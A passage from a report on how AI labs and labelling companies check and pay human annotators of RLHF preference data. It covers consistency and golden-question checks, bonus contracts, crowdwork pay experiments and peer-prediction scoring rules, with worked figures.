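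A low score is also hard to interpret, because the annotator may have had no stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect this to survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. So a company that drops inconsistent annotators may change the majority verdicts in its data as well as reduce noise.

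The formula makes a further assumption about attention. It supposes that a single decision covers both showings, so that an annotator who judged an item carefully the first time does so the second time too. This fits someone who skips certain kinds of item, such as very long ones. It fits less well when attention drifts, since the item may return when she is tired. If she decides afresh each time, both labels are careful only with probability η², and the expected rate becomes

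½ + η²(1 − δ)/2.

With η at 0.8 and δ at zero, consistency falls from 90% to 82%. A company using the original formula would estimate her effort at 0.64. It would still rank annotators in the right order, because η² rises with η, but its pass mark would be too strict. A mark of 90%, meant to require an effort of 0.8, would require about 0.89.

A much bigger problem is the annotator who always picks the longer answer. She picks the same answer both times, so her consistency is 100%, better than the 95% of a careful colleague whose δ is 0.1. Suppose an annotator uses this shortcut, instead of a coin flip, on the items she doesn't judge. If one decision covers both showings, her consistency is

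1 − ηδ/2,

which *falls* as her effort rises. Swapping the positions of the two answers would expose someone who always clicks on the left, because she would contradict herself every time. It does nothing about length. Since shared shortcuts can reverse a ranking that random guesses would only dilute, self-consistency misses the more harmful kind of carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related blind spot. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the company meant something else.

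Checking answers against an expert's may catch an annotator who always chooses the longer one. On items that split careful annotators 80–20, a careful annotator is expected to agree with the expert 68% of the time. If the expert chooses the longer answer 55% of the time, the annotator who always chooses it will agree only 55% of the time. But if the expert chooses it 68% of the time, both annotators will get the same score.

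### Planting questions with known answers

A *golden question* is an item with a known or near-certain answer that the company mixes in with ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that a good golden question should have a near-certain answer and look like the rest of the work.

When the answers to golden questions are certain, honest disagreement is no longer a problem. This pushes c towards 1 in the expert formula, so a careful annotator gets almost every one right, and each mistake is real evidence of carelessness. An annotator with an effort level of 0.8 gets 90% right.

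The table, calculated from the formulas above, shows roughly how many items a company must check to distinguish full care from an effort level of 0.8, if it accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. The numbers hold if careless annotators flip coins and one decision covers both showings of a repeated item.

| Check | Score with full care | Score with η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
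| Expert, items that split 80–20 | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |
| Expert, items that split 95–5 | 91% | 82% | about 190 |
| Same annotator twice, δ = 0.02 | 99% | 89% | about 60 |
| Same annotator twice, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |
| Golden questions with certain answers | 100% | 90% | 29 |

The figure of 1,900 is well above the earlier range of 100 to 500 because counting agreements uses much less information than the ideal test that the range is based on.

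Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model to find golden questions cheaply. For each pair of answers in the dataset, the model estimates the probability that people would prefer answer A, and the company keeps the pairs whose estimates are furthest from 50%. The researchers tested this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Two other reward models gave similar results. The researchers suggest that human experts could then filter the candidates.

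That filtering seems necessary, because if 5% of the golden answers were wrong, a perfectly careful annotator would answer 30 golden questions without being marked wrong only 21% of the time. A reward model may also have learned to favour length from earlier careless raters. Its confidence would then be highest on pairs where the better answer is also the longer one, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass. The company can guard against this by including golden questions whose correct answer is the shorter one.

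Near-certain answers also have the drawback noted earlier, that they catch an annotator who guesses but may miss one who skims. If the reward model puts the preferred answer at 99.99%, a skimmer in the temperature model with η at one half still chooses it about 99% of the time. To catch her, the company needs questions whose answers are certain once she has read closely and easy to miss if she hasn't. A reward model may not find such items, so people would probably have to write them. (Sentinel tasks, which come up later, apply this idea to suggestions made by an AI.)

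### The Prolific experiment

Liu, Cai and colleagues compared their golden questions with the explicit attention checks common in surveys. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each person saw nine prompts and chose the safer of two responses to each. Seven prompts were ordinary and two were checks.

For 45 people, the checks were two golden questions on which a reward model gave one response a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same questions with an added line identifying the item as an attention check and giving the response to select. Everyone knew the task contained a check resembling the other questions. Those who got both checks right received a bonus of half the base pay.

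The ordinary items had fairly clear answers too, so the researchers could use accuracy on them as a measure of care.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better than ordinary questions did, as Liu, Cai and colleagues expected. But the advantage is only about four points, and one ordinary question is worth 14 points of a person's score. If individual scores typically vary by about one question and ten people in each group failed, the standard error of that advantage would be about seven points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

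Some careful people may also have failed the instructed version. The researchers picked at random which response people were told to select, and in one example it was advice on humiliating a former partner online. Someone who took the request for the safer response seriously might well have refused to select it.

The experiment tested how well each kind of check separates careful annotators from careless ones. Because every group had both checks and a bonus, it can't show that golden questions make anyone work harder. Whether they do depends on how the company turns the results into pay. Two questions are far too few to judge an individual. Someone who guesses on every item passes both a quarter of the time, and someone who guesses on half the items passes both 56% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens of golden questions, or as many as a hundred.

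Explicit checks remain common, partly because they are easy to write and nobody can dispute the answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three in each bundle of 30 social media posts and excluded the work of anyone who failed two. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, even though passing earned them a bonus.

Two language models passed that same check, which points to a general weakness of golden questions. An annotator who pastes every item into a chatbot will probably get the easy ones right. For this reason, *Whose Assessment of Distress?* also prohibited AI assistance, blocked known browser agents and flagged people who selected and copied text. The paper acknowledges that no procedure can rule out AI use completely.

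### When annotators learn to spot the checks

A golden question measures the effort an annotator puts into golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that if she can recognise them, she can take care over those and neglect everything else. Suppose she recognises a share r of them and always answers those carefully. Her effort will appear to be

r + (1 − r)η.

If an annotator recognises half of the company's check questions and her effort elsewhere is only 0.2, her effort appears to be 0.6. If she recognises them all, she gets a perfect score while guessing on the rest of her work, and the company trusts her labels more than it would have with no check.

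Anyone who reads an explicit instruction can tell that it is a check. A golden question can also stand out by being too easy. In one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, careful people would split almost evenly on most pairs, so a pair with an obvious answer looks unusual. The need for a clear answer therefore conflicts with the need for the question to look ordinary. The Prolific experiment largely avoided this conflict because its ordinary questions also had clear answers. In real annotation work, golden questions would often be easier to spot.

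Annotators can also identify golden questions by comparing their work. Suppose a company has 100 golden questions and gives each annotator 30 of them at random, while each ordinary item goes to only one person. Two annotators will find about nine items in common, all of them golden. With 1,000 golden questions, they would find about one. Giving many ordinary items to more than one annotator would make the overlap less revealing, but the company would have to pay for the extra labels. The company could also keep producing new golden questions by altering items that already have trusted labels and having people audit the changes, a remedy Liu, Cai and colleagues mention from earlier work on crowdsourcing.

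## Which pay scheme makes careful work the annotator's best choice?

A check changes how an annotator works only if her pay depends on the result. Even then, a company that sees only whether she passed or failed imperfect checks has to pay more than it would if it could see η, accept less careful work, or both. Economists judge a pay rule by the gap between its profit and the first-best profit, which is the most the company could earn if it could see η.

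### A bonus for every label that passes

Suppose that care costs the annotator kη²/2 per item, with k = $0.20, so full care costs her the equivalent of 10 cents. The company checks every item and pays her a bonus b for each label that passes. As with the expert and self-consistency checks, a label passes with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c is higher for a more informative check. Per item, she expects to gain

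b(1 + cη)/2 − kη²/2.

A small increase in η raises her expected pay at the rate bc/2 and her cost at the rate kη. She stops where the two are equal:

η = bc / (2k).

The table, calculated from these formulas, shows what the company must pay to reach η = 0.9.

| Per item | Good check, c = 0.9 | Poor check, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a pass | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Chance of a pass | 90.5% | 63.5% |
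| Expected pay | $0.36 | $0.76 |
| Cost of her effort | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Surplus she keeps | $0.28 | $0.68 |

The poor check is expensive because an annotator who guesses still passes half the time. With a $1.20 bonus, she would average 60 cents an item without reading anything, so careful work has to pay more than that.

In theory, the company could recover the surplus by charging the annotator an entry fee. With the good check, the fee would be 28 cents an item, so she would gain 12 cents on a pass and lose 28 cents on a failure. On average, this would just cover her effort. Liu and colleagues show that if an annotator doesn't mind risk, such a rule reaches the first-best however few items the company checks. But few annotators would agree to pay for their mistakes, and if pay can't fall below zero, the annotator keeps the surplus.

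The company would have had to pay some of this surplus anyway, because her time also has value. If an item takes three minutes, 28 cents comes to $5.60 an hour, and she might refuse to work for less. With the poor check she keeps $13.60 an hour, which is more likely to exceed the least she would have accepted.

Suppose that a label is worth 60 × η cents to the company. Ignoring the value of her time and the cost of checking, the first-best is full care, with a profit of 50 cents an item. With the good check and a target of η = 0.9, the company pays 36 cents for a label worth 54 cents, a profit of 18 cents. With the poor check, the same target loses 22 cents an item. Smaller bonuses also lose money, so the company would do better not to buy the labels.

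### Many checks and annotators who dislike risk

Checking every item is rarely practical. The company could check one item in ten and pay $4 instead of 40 cents for each pass. As long as the annotator can't tell which items it will check, her average pay and her best choice of η stay the same. The same holds if the company checks a single item in a batch of 1,000 and pays $400 for a pass, but an annotator who worked at η = 0.9 would have almost a one in ten chance of earning nothing for the whole batch.

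Most people would want extra pay to accept that risk. In Liu and colleagues' model, the gap from the first-best is therefore roughly proportional to the variance of the annotator's pay. They compare how fast the gap shrinks under two simple pay rules as the company checks more items. Under *linear pay*, the annotator's pay rises in a straight line with the share of checks she passes. Under a *pass-or-fail bonus*, she gets a fixed sum if she passes enough checks to reach a set mark, and only her base pay otherwise.

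The gap shrinks at a rate of 1/n under linear pay and 1/√(n log n) under the bonus, where n is the number of checked items. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the gap to a hundredth of its size under linear pay and to about a fourteenth under the bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no pay rule can shrink the gap faster than 1/n.

The rate for linear pay comes from averaging, since the variance of an average of n checks falls in proportion to 1/n. The rate for the bonus is slower because of how the annotator responds to the pass mark. A little more care matters to her only when she is near the mark, because far above it she would pass anyway. She therefore raises η past the mark until more care no longer improves her chances enough to be worth the effort. This gives her some margin of safety, but she still sometimes fails.

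The company can't remove this risk by lowering the mark, because the annotator would lower η too. More checks help, since her score then reflects her effort more closely, but she responds partly by aiming less far above the mark. Her chance of failing therefore falls only at the rate 1/√(n log n). The bonus can't shrink along with that chance, because it has to be worth her effort on the entire batch, or she would guess instead.

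The next table, also calculated from the formulas, applies three rules to a batch of 1,000 items, 100 of which the company secretly checks. With c = 0.9, each rule makes η = 0.9 her best choice, and her effort costs the equivalent of $81.

| Pay rule | Average pay at η = 0.9 | Standard deviation of pay | Average pay for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 for every pass | $362 | $12 | $200 |
| $4 for every pass after the 66th | $98 | $12 | $0 |
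| $104 for 86 passes or more | $99 | $23 | $0 |

The company can remove most of the annotator's surplus without ever charging her, using either of the last two rules. Someone who guesses passes about 50 of 100 checks and earns nothing. The bonus makes pay about twice as variable as the straight scale that starts at 66. About 5% of the annotators who do what the company wanted miss the whole $104 bonus, whereas an unlucky run on the straight scale costs them a few dollars.

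Better checks reduce the risk under either rule. Liu and colleagues measure how informative a check is by its Fisher information, which here equals c²/(1 − c²η²). At η = 0.9 this is about 2.4 for the good check and 0.1 for the poor one. With the poor check, the standard deviation under linear pay would be $58 instead of $12. The company would need about 2,400 checks to bring it back to $12, which is more than the number of items in the batch.

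An earlier paper, *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023), was more favourable to bonuses. It found that schemes with only two levels of pay approach the first-best as fast as any rule can, and in its setting the gap shrinks exponentially with the amount of data. The results differ because the worker in that paper chooses from a limited list of effort levels. Suppose an annotator can only take full care or guess, and c is 0.9. With 20 checks and a pass mark of 14, a careful annotator fails about once in 30,000 batches, while a guesser passes about 6% of the time. The bonus therefore carries almost no risk for an annotator who works. The company must set a lenient cutoff to get the fastest rate, because a careful annotator who might fail wants compensation, while a guesser who occasionally passes does little harm.

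An annotator who can choose any η would put in less effort under that lenient mark. Fourteen passes out of 20 correspond to an η of only 0.44, so she would aim a little above that. Liu and colleagues consider a continuous choice more natural for annotation, and Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the slow rate for bonuses to a broad class of statistical tests. But if the company mainly wants to deter random clicking, the model with two effort levels may be close enough, and a lenient bonus is easier to explain than a sliding scale. The advantage of linear pay also depends on how much annotators mind the risk, which may not be much when only a few dollars are at stake.

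### Paying for what the company can measure

These models treat annotation as a single task that can be done better or worse. Real annotation has several parts, such as checking facts, noticing tone and following the instructions, and the company's checks usually cover some parts better than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that pay then affects where people direct their effort as well as how much effort they make. Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

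Holmström and Milgrom suppose that a worker has a single pool of attention to divide between tasks. Unlike the annotator in the contract models above, their worker will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and up to that amount she is happy to divide her attention as the employer asks. If the employer pays a bonus for one task and leaves the other unmeasured, she gives all her attention to the first because only that task earns her more. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer's best linear pay rule is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

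Annotation rarely fits those conditions exactly, because a label from someone who checked only the facts is still useful. But Holmström and Milgrom also conclude more generally that the reward for a task should be weaker when performance in competing tasks is harder to measure. This makes three common targets risky for annotation.

Speed is the easiest aspect of the work to measure. Suppose a company pays $1 per comparison, and a comparison takes four minutes to read properly and one minute to skim. The careful annotator earns $15 an hour and the skimmer earns $60, so the company pays four times as much per hour for skimming.

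*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers pay people in studies of decisions made with AI, suggests bonuses for in-depth explanations if explaining matters. But a company that used word count to judge the depth of annotators' explanations or sample answers would get padding, because writing more is the easiest way to look thorough.

A bonus for agreeing with an expert or with other annotators rewards predicting what they will say, even though agreement looks closer to what the company wants. If an annotator expects most people to overlook a subtle error in the more fluent answer, finding it would take time and could lose her the bonus. Agreement targets do seem to affect behaviour. Shaw and colleagues compared fourteen incentive schemes for online workers, four of which tied pay to performance. Of those four, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers changed performance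 significantly, according to *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015).

Holmström and Milgrom find that one remedy is to group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, and to reserve strong incentives for the first. A labelling company might pay some annotators a bonus for finding planted factual errors, and pay others a fixed wage to say which answer they like better. No bonus would then distract the second group from comparing answers.

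### Experiments on pay and quality

Mason and Watts reported two experiments in 2009 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than workers who earned less. A quota, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent rate per piece.

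Ho and colleagues studied when bonuses improve quality. In their first experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers looked for 20 spelling errors planted in an article. Everyone had accepted the task for 50 cents. Some then learned they would get an extra dollar whatever they did, while others learned they would get it only if they found 75% of the errors that other workers found.

Workers offered a conditional bonus and workers given an unconditional one both found about 1.3 more errors on average than workers who got no bonus. But average pay was $0.97 with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 with the unconditional one, because fewer than half the workers earned the conditional bonus. The improvement is modest, and the statistical evidence for it is not strong (p-values of about 0.04 after correction for multiple comparisons).

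It is odd that an unconditional dollar helped, given what Mason and Watts had found. Ho and colleagues think that workers treated even flat pay as conditional, because a requester on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, which costs the worker the fee and damages their record. To test this, the researchers told some workers that finding a single error would guarantee their pay. Among those with no bonus, the guarantee lowered the average by 1.5 errors. In the model that Ho and colleagues propose, a worker weighs the cost of quality against

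base pay × perceived chance of acceptance + bonus × perceived chance of earning it.

Higher base pay gives workers more to lose, and so more reason to be careful, if they are unsure how good their work must be. It has little effect if the task is easy or the standard is clear, as in much earlier research.

The small size of the drop also shows that people who needed to find only one error to secure their pay kept looking for more, as Holmström and Milgrom's worker would. A model in which flat pay leads to η = 0 therefore underestimates their effort.

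The researchers next varied the bonus. Adding five cents to a 50-cent base had almost no effect. Workers found about 1.4 more errors for each additional dollar, with diminishing returns. Shaw and colleagues may have seen so little effect because their bonus was three cents on a base of 30 cents. A tiny bonus may even do harm. Gneezy and Rustichini found that students answered fewer test questions correctly for a very small reward than for none, perhaps because the reward displaced their own motivation to do well.

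The exact pass mark mattered less. Marks of 25% and 75% gave similar results, while a mark of 100% gave no clear improvement, possibly because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "25% of the errors found by others" found 1.9 more errors than workers who had to find five, although the two targets were nearly the same. The first group didn't know how many errors there were, so they may have aimed higher to be safe. If annotators respond similarly, a company might get more careful work by leaving the pass mark vague, although people could reasonably object to not knowing what they have to do to be paid.

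The bonus's effect also depended on the task. A conditional bonus improved accuracy when workers compared pairs of images to spot small differences. It had at most a marginal effect on copying out handwriting, where workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of words right. It had no detectable effect on transcribing speech with heavy accents, even though accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%. Workers who spent longer did better on the spelling-error and image-pair tasks, but not on the transcription tasks. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help only when extra effort can improve the result. They suggest running a small pilot at flat pay and plotting time against quality before offering a bonus.

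Preference labels probably include both kinds of task. An annotator who reads more closely may find a wrong figure, and a bonus could pay for that extra effort. When two answers differ only in taste, more reading may do little. The pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend would show a company on which items more effort improves the labels, although annotators who take longer may simply be more conscientious.

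More recently, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2025) tested how instructions and pay affect the accuracy of annotators who label data for AI. The study assigned 307 annotators to six groups. Those given clear rules outperformed those given vague standards by 14%, and an additional financial incentive also raised accuracy significantly. The group with both was the most accurate, at 87.5%. So a company unhappy with its labels may gain as much from rewriting the instructions as from adding a bonus, and it pays for the rewriting only once.

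Praise seems to be a poor substitute for money. *Motivating Crowdworkers with Nonmonetary Incentives and Payment Framing* (Adena, Janowska-Widomska and Harke, 2026) reports a field experiment with over 5,500 online workers whose output was hard to measure. Automated messages such as "Great work!" made people more satisfied with the job but had little effect on how well they did it. Describing pay as something they could lose worked only slightly better than describing it as something they could gain.

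Pay also influences who takes the job. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) let data-entry workers choose between a piece rate and a fixed wage whose level he randomised. He found evidence of moral hazard and adverse selection. Adverse selection here means that fixed wages appeal most to people who expect to produce little. A labelling company that moves everyone to a fixed wage should therefore expect some change in who applies, as well as in how hard they work.

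None of these completed experiments varied the pay of people giving preference labels. A planned experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) may come closer, since it will vary base pay and bonuses for about 3,000 people on tasks that include data labelling. It will also ask participants about their AI use, which matters because bonuses may encourage people to hand the work to a chatbot. In the laboratory experiment in *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption* (2026), people used a language model more under performance pay or tournaments than when they were paid a lump sum.

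### How labelling companies pay

Labelling companies mostly pay by the task or by the hour. Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI laboratories, recommends starting with hourly pay and says that many of the top laboratories it works with have adopted it. Mercor's *Incentive Structures* gives much the same reasons as the multitask argument. Annotators paid by the task speed through the instructions, take shortcuts and do the minimum needed to stay out of trouble. They also skip difficult items, so the dataset has too few of the cases where careful judgment would be most useful.

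A rate per task is also hard to keep fair. Changing the instructions changes how long each task takes, and Mercor says that setting a new price can take weeks. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, adds that a flat rate per item can leave some people with very low hourly pay because completion times vary widely. The review recommends basing pay on observed completion times and paying more for complex items. It also warns against strict time limits, which reduce performance and satisfaction.

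Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but doesn't reward care, since an annotator can take her time and still not read closely. Mercor acknowledges that hourly annotators have no incentive to be efficient, and suggests tracking their time, following up on outliers, and hiring experts who find the work meaningful. It also describes mixed schemes, each with a drawback. A per-task bonus on top of an hourly wage discourages dawdling but brings back some of the pressure to rush, so Mercor suggests combining it with a quality requirement. A cap on paid time per task steers people away from complex items. Paying more for higher quality requires an objective rating, which annotators will dispute.

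Mercor has a stake in this advice. It charges clients a fixed percentage of what annotators earn, so it makes more money when wages are higher or hours are longer. Mercor admits that this arrangement can tempt a supplier to recommend overqualified people. The objections to paying per task are still plausible because they match the theory's predictions, but the document includes no data comparing per-task and hourly pay. *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?*, a guide from another labelling company based on interviews with annotators and their clients, describes advantages and drawbacks of both.

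Mercor also recommends hiring most annotators as independent contractors, because projects are unpredictable in length. Contract work doesn't suit hourly pay well. Holmström and Milgrom argue that when an employer can't measure performance well, it should pay a fixed wage and limit what else workers can do with their time. In the United States, contractors must have more freedom than employees over how and when they work, which makes such limits harder to impose. The time-tracking software that Mercor mentions may partly make up for this, but it doesn't measure how attentive annotators are during the hours it records.

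### Buying labels at auction

A company that doesn't know what to pay could ask annotators to bid. In a *second-price auction* for a labelling job, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. An annotator's own bid doesn't change what she is paid if she wins, so she does best to bid the lowest amount she would accept. If she bids higher, she may lose a job that would have paid enough, and if she bids lower, she may win one that pays too little.

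The auction reveals the lowest pay an annotator would accept, but not how well she will do the work. Someone who plans to guess can accept the least, so without good checks the auction would tend to select careless people. *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds* (Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues, 2016) addresses quality with a method for buying numerical labels on a limited budget. The method learns which annotators are most precise and adds a payment scheme meant to make it worthwhile for each person to give her best effort.

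*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) uses an auction in RLHF, but the bidders are language models that supply the answers, and no human annotator takes part. Each of four models submits an answer, and the buyer treats its length as a measure of quality. The buyer takes the two longest answers and pays both suppliers according to the length of the second-longest. The runner-up could therefore earn more by writing a longer answer, although Zhang and Duan present the mechanism as one that makes honest bidding the best strategy. With two winners, the usual remedy is to base the price on the best losing bid. Zhang and Duan assume honest bids in their experiments and don't test whether suppliers would pad their answers.

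## Can raters be paid for honesty when nobody knows the right answer?

Expert checks and golden questions both depend on someone whose answer the company already trusts. For much of what a company asks its raters, no such person exists or has the time. But the company can usually get a second rater's answer to the same item. *Peer prediction* is the general name for rules that pay a rater based only on how her reports relate to those of other raters.

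### Paying raters to agree

The simplest rule is *agreement pay*. A rater earns a fixed sum whenever her answer matches that of another randomly chosen rater.

Suppose raters judge whether a chatbot's answers are harmful, and one answer in ten is. A rater who reads carefully is right 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is harmful. Two careful raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

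Suppose one of them reads an answer and thinks it is harmful. Harmful answers that look harmful make up 8% of all items, while harmless answers that look harmful make up 18%. So there is only an 8/26, or 31%, chance that the answer is harmful, and a 38% chance that the other rater will call it harmful. She earns more by reporting "harmless", against her own judgment. She doesn't even need to read the answer, because always saying "harmless" matches a careful colleague 74% of the time. If both raters do this, they always agree and the company never learns of a harmful answer.

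Paying raters for agreement works better when a rater, whichever judgment she reaches, can expect a peer to reach the same one more than half the time. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) uses this condition to explain when the rule is truthful. If half of the chatbot's answers were harmful, a careful rater who saw harm would expect her peer to see it too 68% of the time, so she would do best to report it. But two raters who always said "harmless" would still agree every time and be paid for it.

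Economists call a pattern of behaviour an *equilibrium* if no one can gain by changing only their own behaviour. When raters are paid for agreeing with each other, careful honesty on balanced items is an equilibrium if the reward makes up for the effort. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to always say "harmless", and raters then earn more without doing any work.

### Using what people expect others to say

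Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the peer-prediction method in 2005. They treat a rater's report as a forecast of what her peer will report, and pay her for the quality of that forecast. The payment follows a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster earns the most on average by stating her true beliefs.

In the example with one harmful answer in ten, a report of "harmful" implies a 38% chance that the peer will say "harmful". A report of "harmless" implies a 22% chance. The company can pay the rater

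1 − (x − f)²,

where f is the forecast that her report implies and x is 1 if the peer says "harmful" and 0 otherwise. If she thinks the answer harmful, she earns 0.763 on average by saying so and 0.735 by saying "harmless". She now does better to report what she saw, even though her peer will probably disagree with her.

To compute the forecasts, the company has to know how common harmful answers are and how often raters label them correctly. The method also leaves the lazy equilibrium in place. If everyone always says "harmless", everyone earns 0.953, compared with an average of 0.813 for careful honesty. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) cites earlier work that found this problem in several such mechanisms.

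Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, doesn't require the company to know those probabilities. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. She earns more if her prediction is accurate, and also if her own answer is more common than the raters predicted.

This second reward favours honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more people to share it than those who don't hold it. In the example, raters who see harm predict that 38% will report it, and the others predict 22%. If the answer is harmful, about 80% of careful raters will say so, although on average they predicted about 35%. "Harmful" is then more common than predicted and earns the reward. If the answer is harmless, about 20% will call it harmful, against an average prediction of 25%, so "harmless" is more common than predicted and earns the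 reward.

The truth serum guarantees honesty only when a very large number of raters judge the same item. Labelling companies can seldom afford more than a few, and the second question adds time to every item. Witkowski and Parkes developed a version for small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that raters can earn its highest possible reward by all blindly giving the same answer.

Both methods also assume that raters already have an opinion to report. A diner who has eaten at the restaurant does, and needs only a reason to describe it truthfully, but an annotator has to do the work of reading before she has an opinion.

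### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a payment rule for raters who choose how much effort to put in. It requires each rater to label several items, some of which other raters also label.

For an item that two raters share, the company gives a rater one point if their answers match. It then takes another item that only she labelled and another that only her peer labelled, and deducts a point if *those* answers match. Finally, it multiplies the result by a sum of money, the scale. (The company can also use many unshared items to estimate how often the two would match by chance.)

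The deduction removes the agreement that would occur even if answers had nothing to do with the items. On balanced yes-or-no items, two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time match on 68% of shared items and 50% of unshared ones, so each scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. Two raters who always say "yes" match on every item, shared or not, so they score zero. A rater who answers by tossing a coin, even a biased one, also averages zero.

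The table, calculated from these rules, compares the new score with plain agreement.

| What the two raters do | Agreement, balanced items | Agreement minus chance, balanced items | Agreement, one harmful in ten | Agreement minus chance, one harmful in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge with care | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| One judges with care, the other always says "harmless" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
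| Both always say "harmless" | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

For two equally accurate raters, the general formula for the score is

2(2a − 1)² × s(1 − s),

where a is their accuracy and s is the share of items whose true answer is "yes". (The simplified formula that Dasgupta and Ghosh print leaves out the factor of 2, though the full expression from which they derive it is correct.) Lopsided items leave less room for informative agreement, which is why the score falls to 0.06 when only one answer in ten is harmful.

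If judging an item carefully costs a rater the equivalent of 9 cents, the scale must be at least $0.50, since 0.18 × $0.50 is 9 cents. For the lopsided items it must be at least $1.39.

Those are minimum figures, and the rule would cost more in practice. A rater's score on a single item can be negative, and few people would accept a job that sometimes charges them. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score. At $0.50 a point, a careful rater then averages 59 cents an item instead of 9, and a guesser averages 50 cents. Pay also varies by chance. Without the extra point, careful work on 100 items earns $9 on average with a standard deviation of about $3.40, which would put off an annotator who dislikes risk.

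Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, provided the scale is large enough and every rater who tries is right more than half the time. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays raters more. One equilibrium, in which everyone works hard and then reports the opposite of what they saw, pays the same, but raters seem unlikely to settle on it. The second proof depends on an important condition, that raters can't tell items apart before putting in any effort.

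Their rule also makes each rater's incentive depend on how hard the others work. If a rater's peers take care over only half of their items, her careful work scores 0.09 instead of 0.18, and the company has to double the scale to keep her working. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a tiny chance of meeting a trusted, honest peer rules out the equilibrium in which everyone guesses, provided the scale can be as large as necessary. If one peer in a hundred is trusted and the rest guess, the scale has to be $50. Once everyone is working, the company would pay about $9 an item for 9 cents' worth of effort.

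Later researchers extended the rule beyond yes-or-no answers. Raters often use a scale such as "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same", and two careful people may choose neighbouring points on it. In the *correlated agreement* mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues, a pair of answers earns a point if careful raters give that pair more often than by chance, even if the two answers differ. The company then pairs one answer from each rater on items they didn't share, and deducts a point if this second pair passes the same test.

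Scoring is harder when the company mixes questions on which "yes" is common with questions on which it is rare, because a deduction based on one kind can be wrong for the other. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three types of question in which honest raters average a negative score while someone who always gives the same answer averages about 0.15. The paper's remedy is to calculate, separately for each type of question, how often each pair of answers would occur by chance given the mix of other questions. The company can estimate these rates from the raters' own reports, but it needs many reports on each type. Mandal and colleagues tested the remedy only in simulations based on answers to questions about places on a maps platform, such as whether a restaurant is noisy.

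### When raters share a shortcut

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that raters can nearly always tell items apart before putting in effort. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. Every student can see an essay's length, formatting and number of grammatical mistakes at a glance, but these features may have little to do with its quality.

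Suppose two raters call an answer harmful whenever it mentions a drug or a weapon. Half of the answers do, and in this example they are no more likely to be harmful than the others. The raters always agree on a shared item and agree half the time on unshared items. Each rater's score is the difference, 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times the 0.18 that careful raters earn. At a scale of $0.50, the shortcut earns 25 cents an item for almost no work, while careful work earns 9 cents and takes effort worth 9 cents.

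The deduction fails here because it removes only agreement unrelated to the items. The shortcut's answers depend on the items, but not on the feature the company cares about.

A lone rater gains nothing by taking this shortcut while her peers work carefully, because her answers then match theirs only by chance. But many real shortcuts are partly informative. If the shortcut gives the true answer 60% of the time, she scores 0.06 against careful peers. That earns her 3 cents for no effort, while careful work still leaves her with nothing after its cost. The company would have to raise the scale from $0.50 to $0.75 to make careful work worthwhile, and even then, everyone taking the shortcut would remain an equilibrium that pays raters more.

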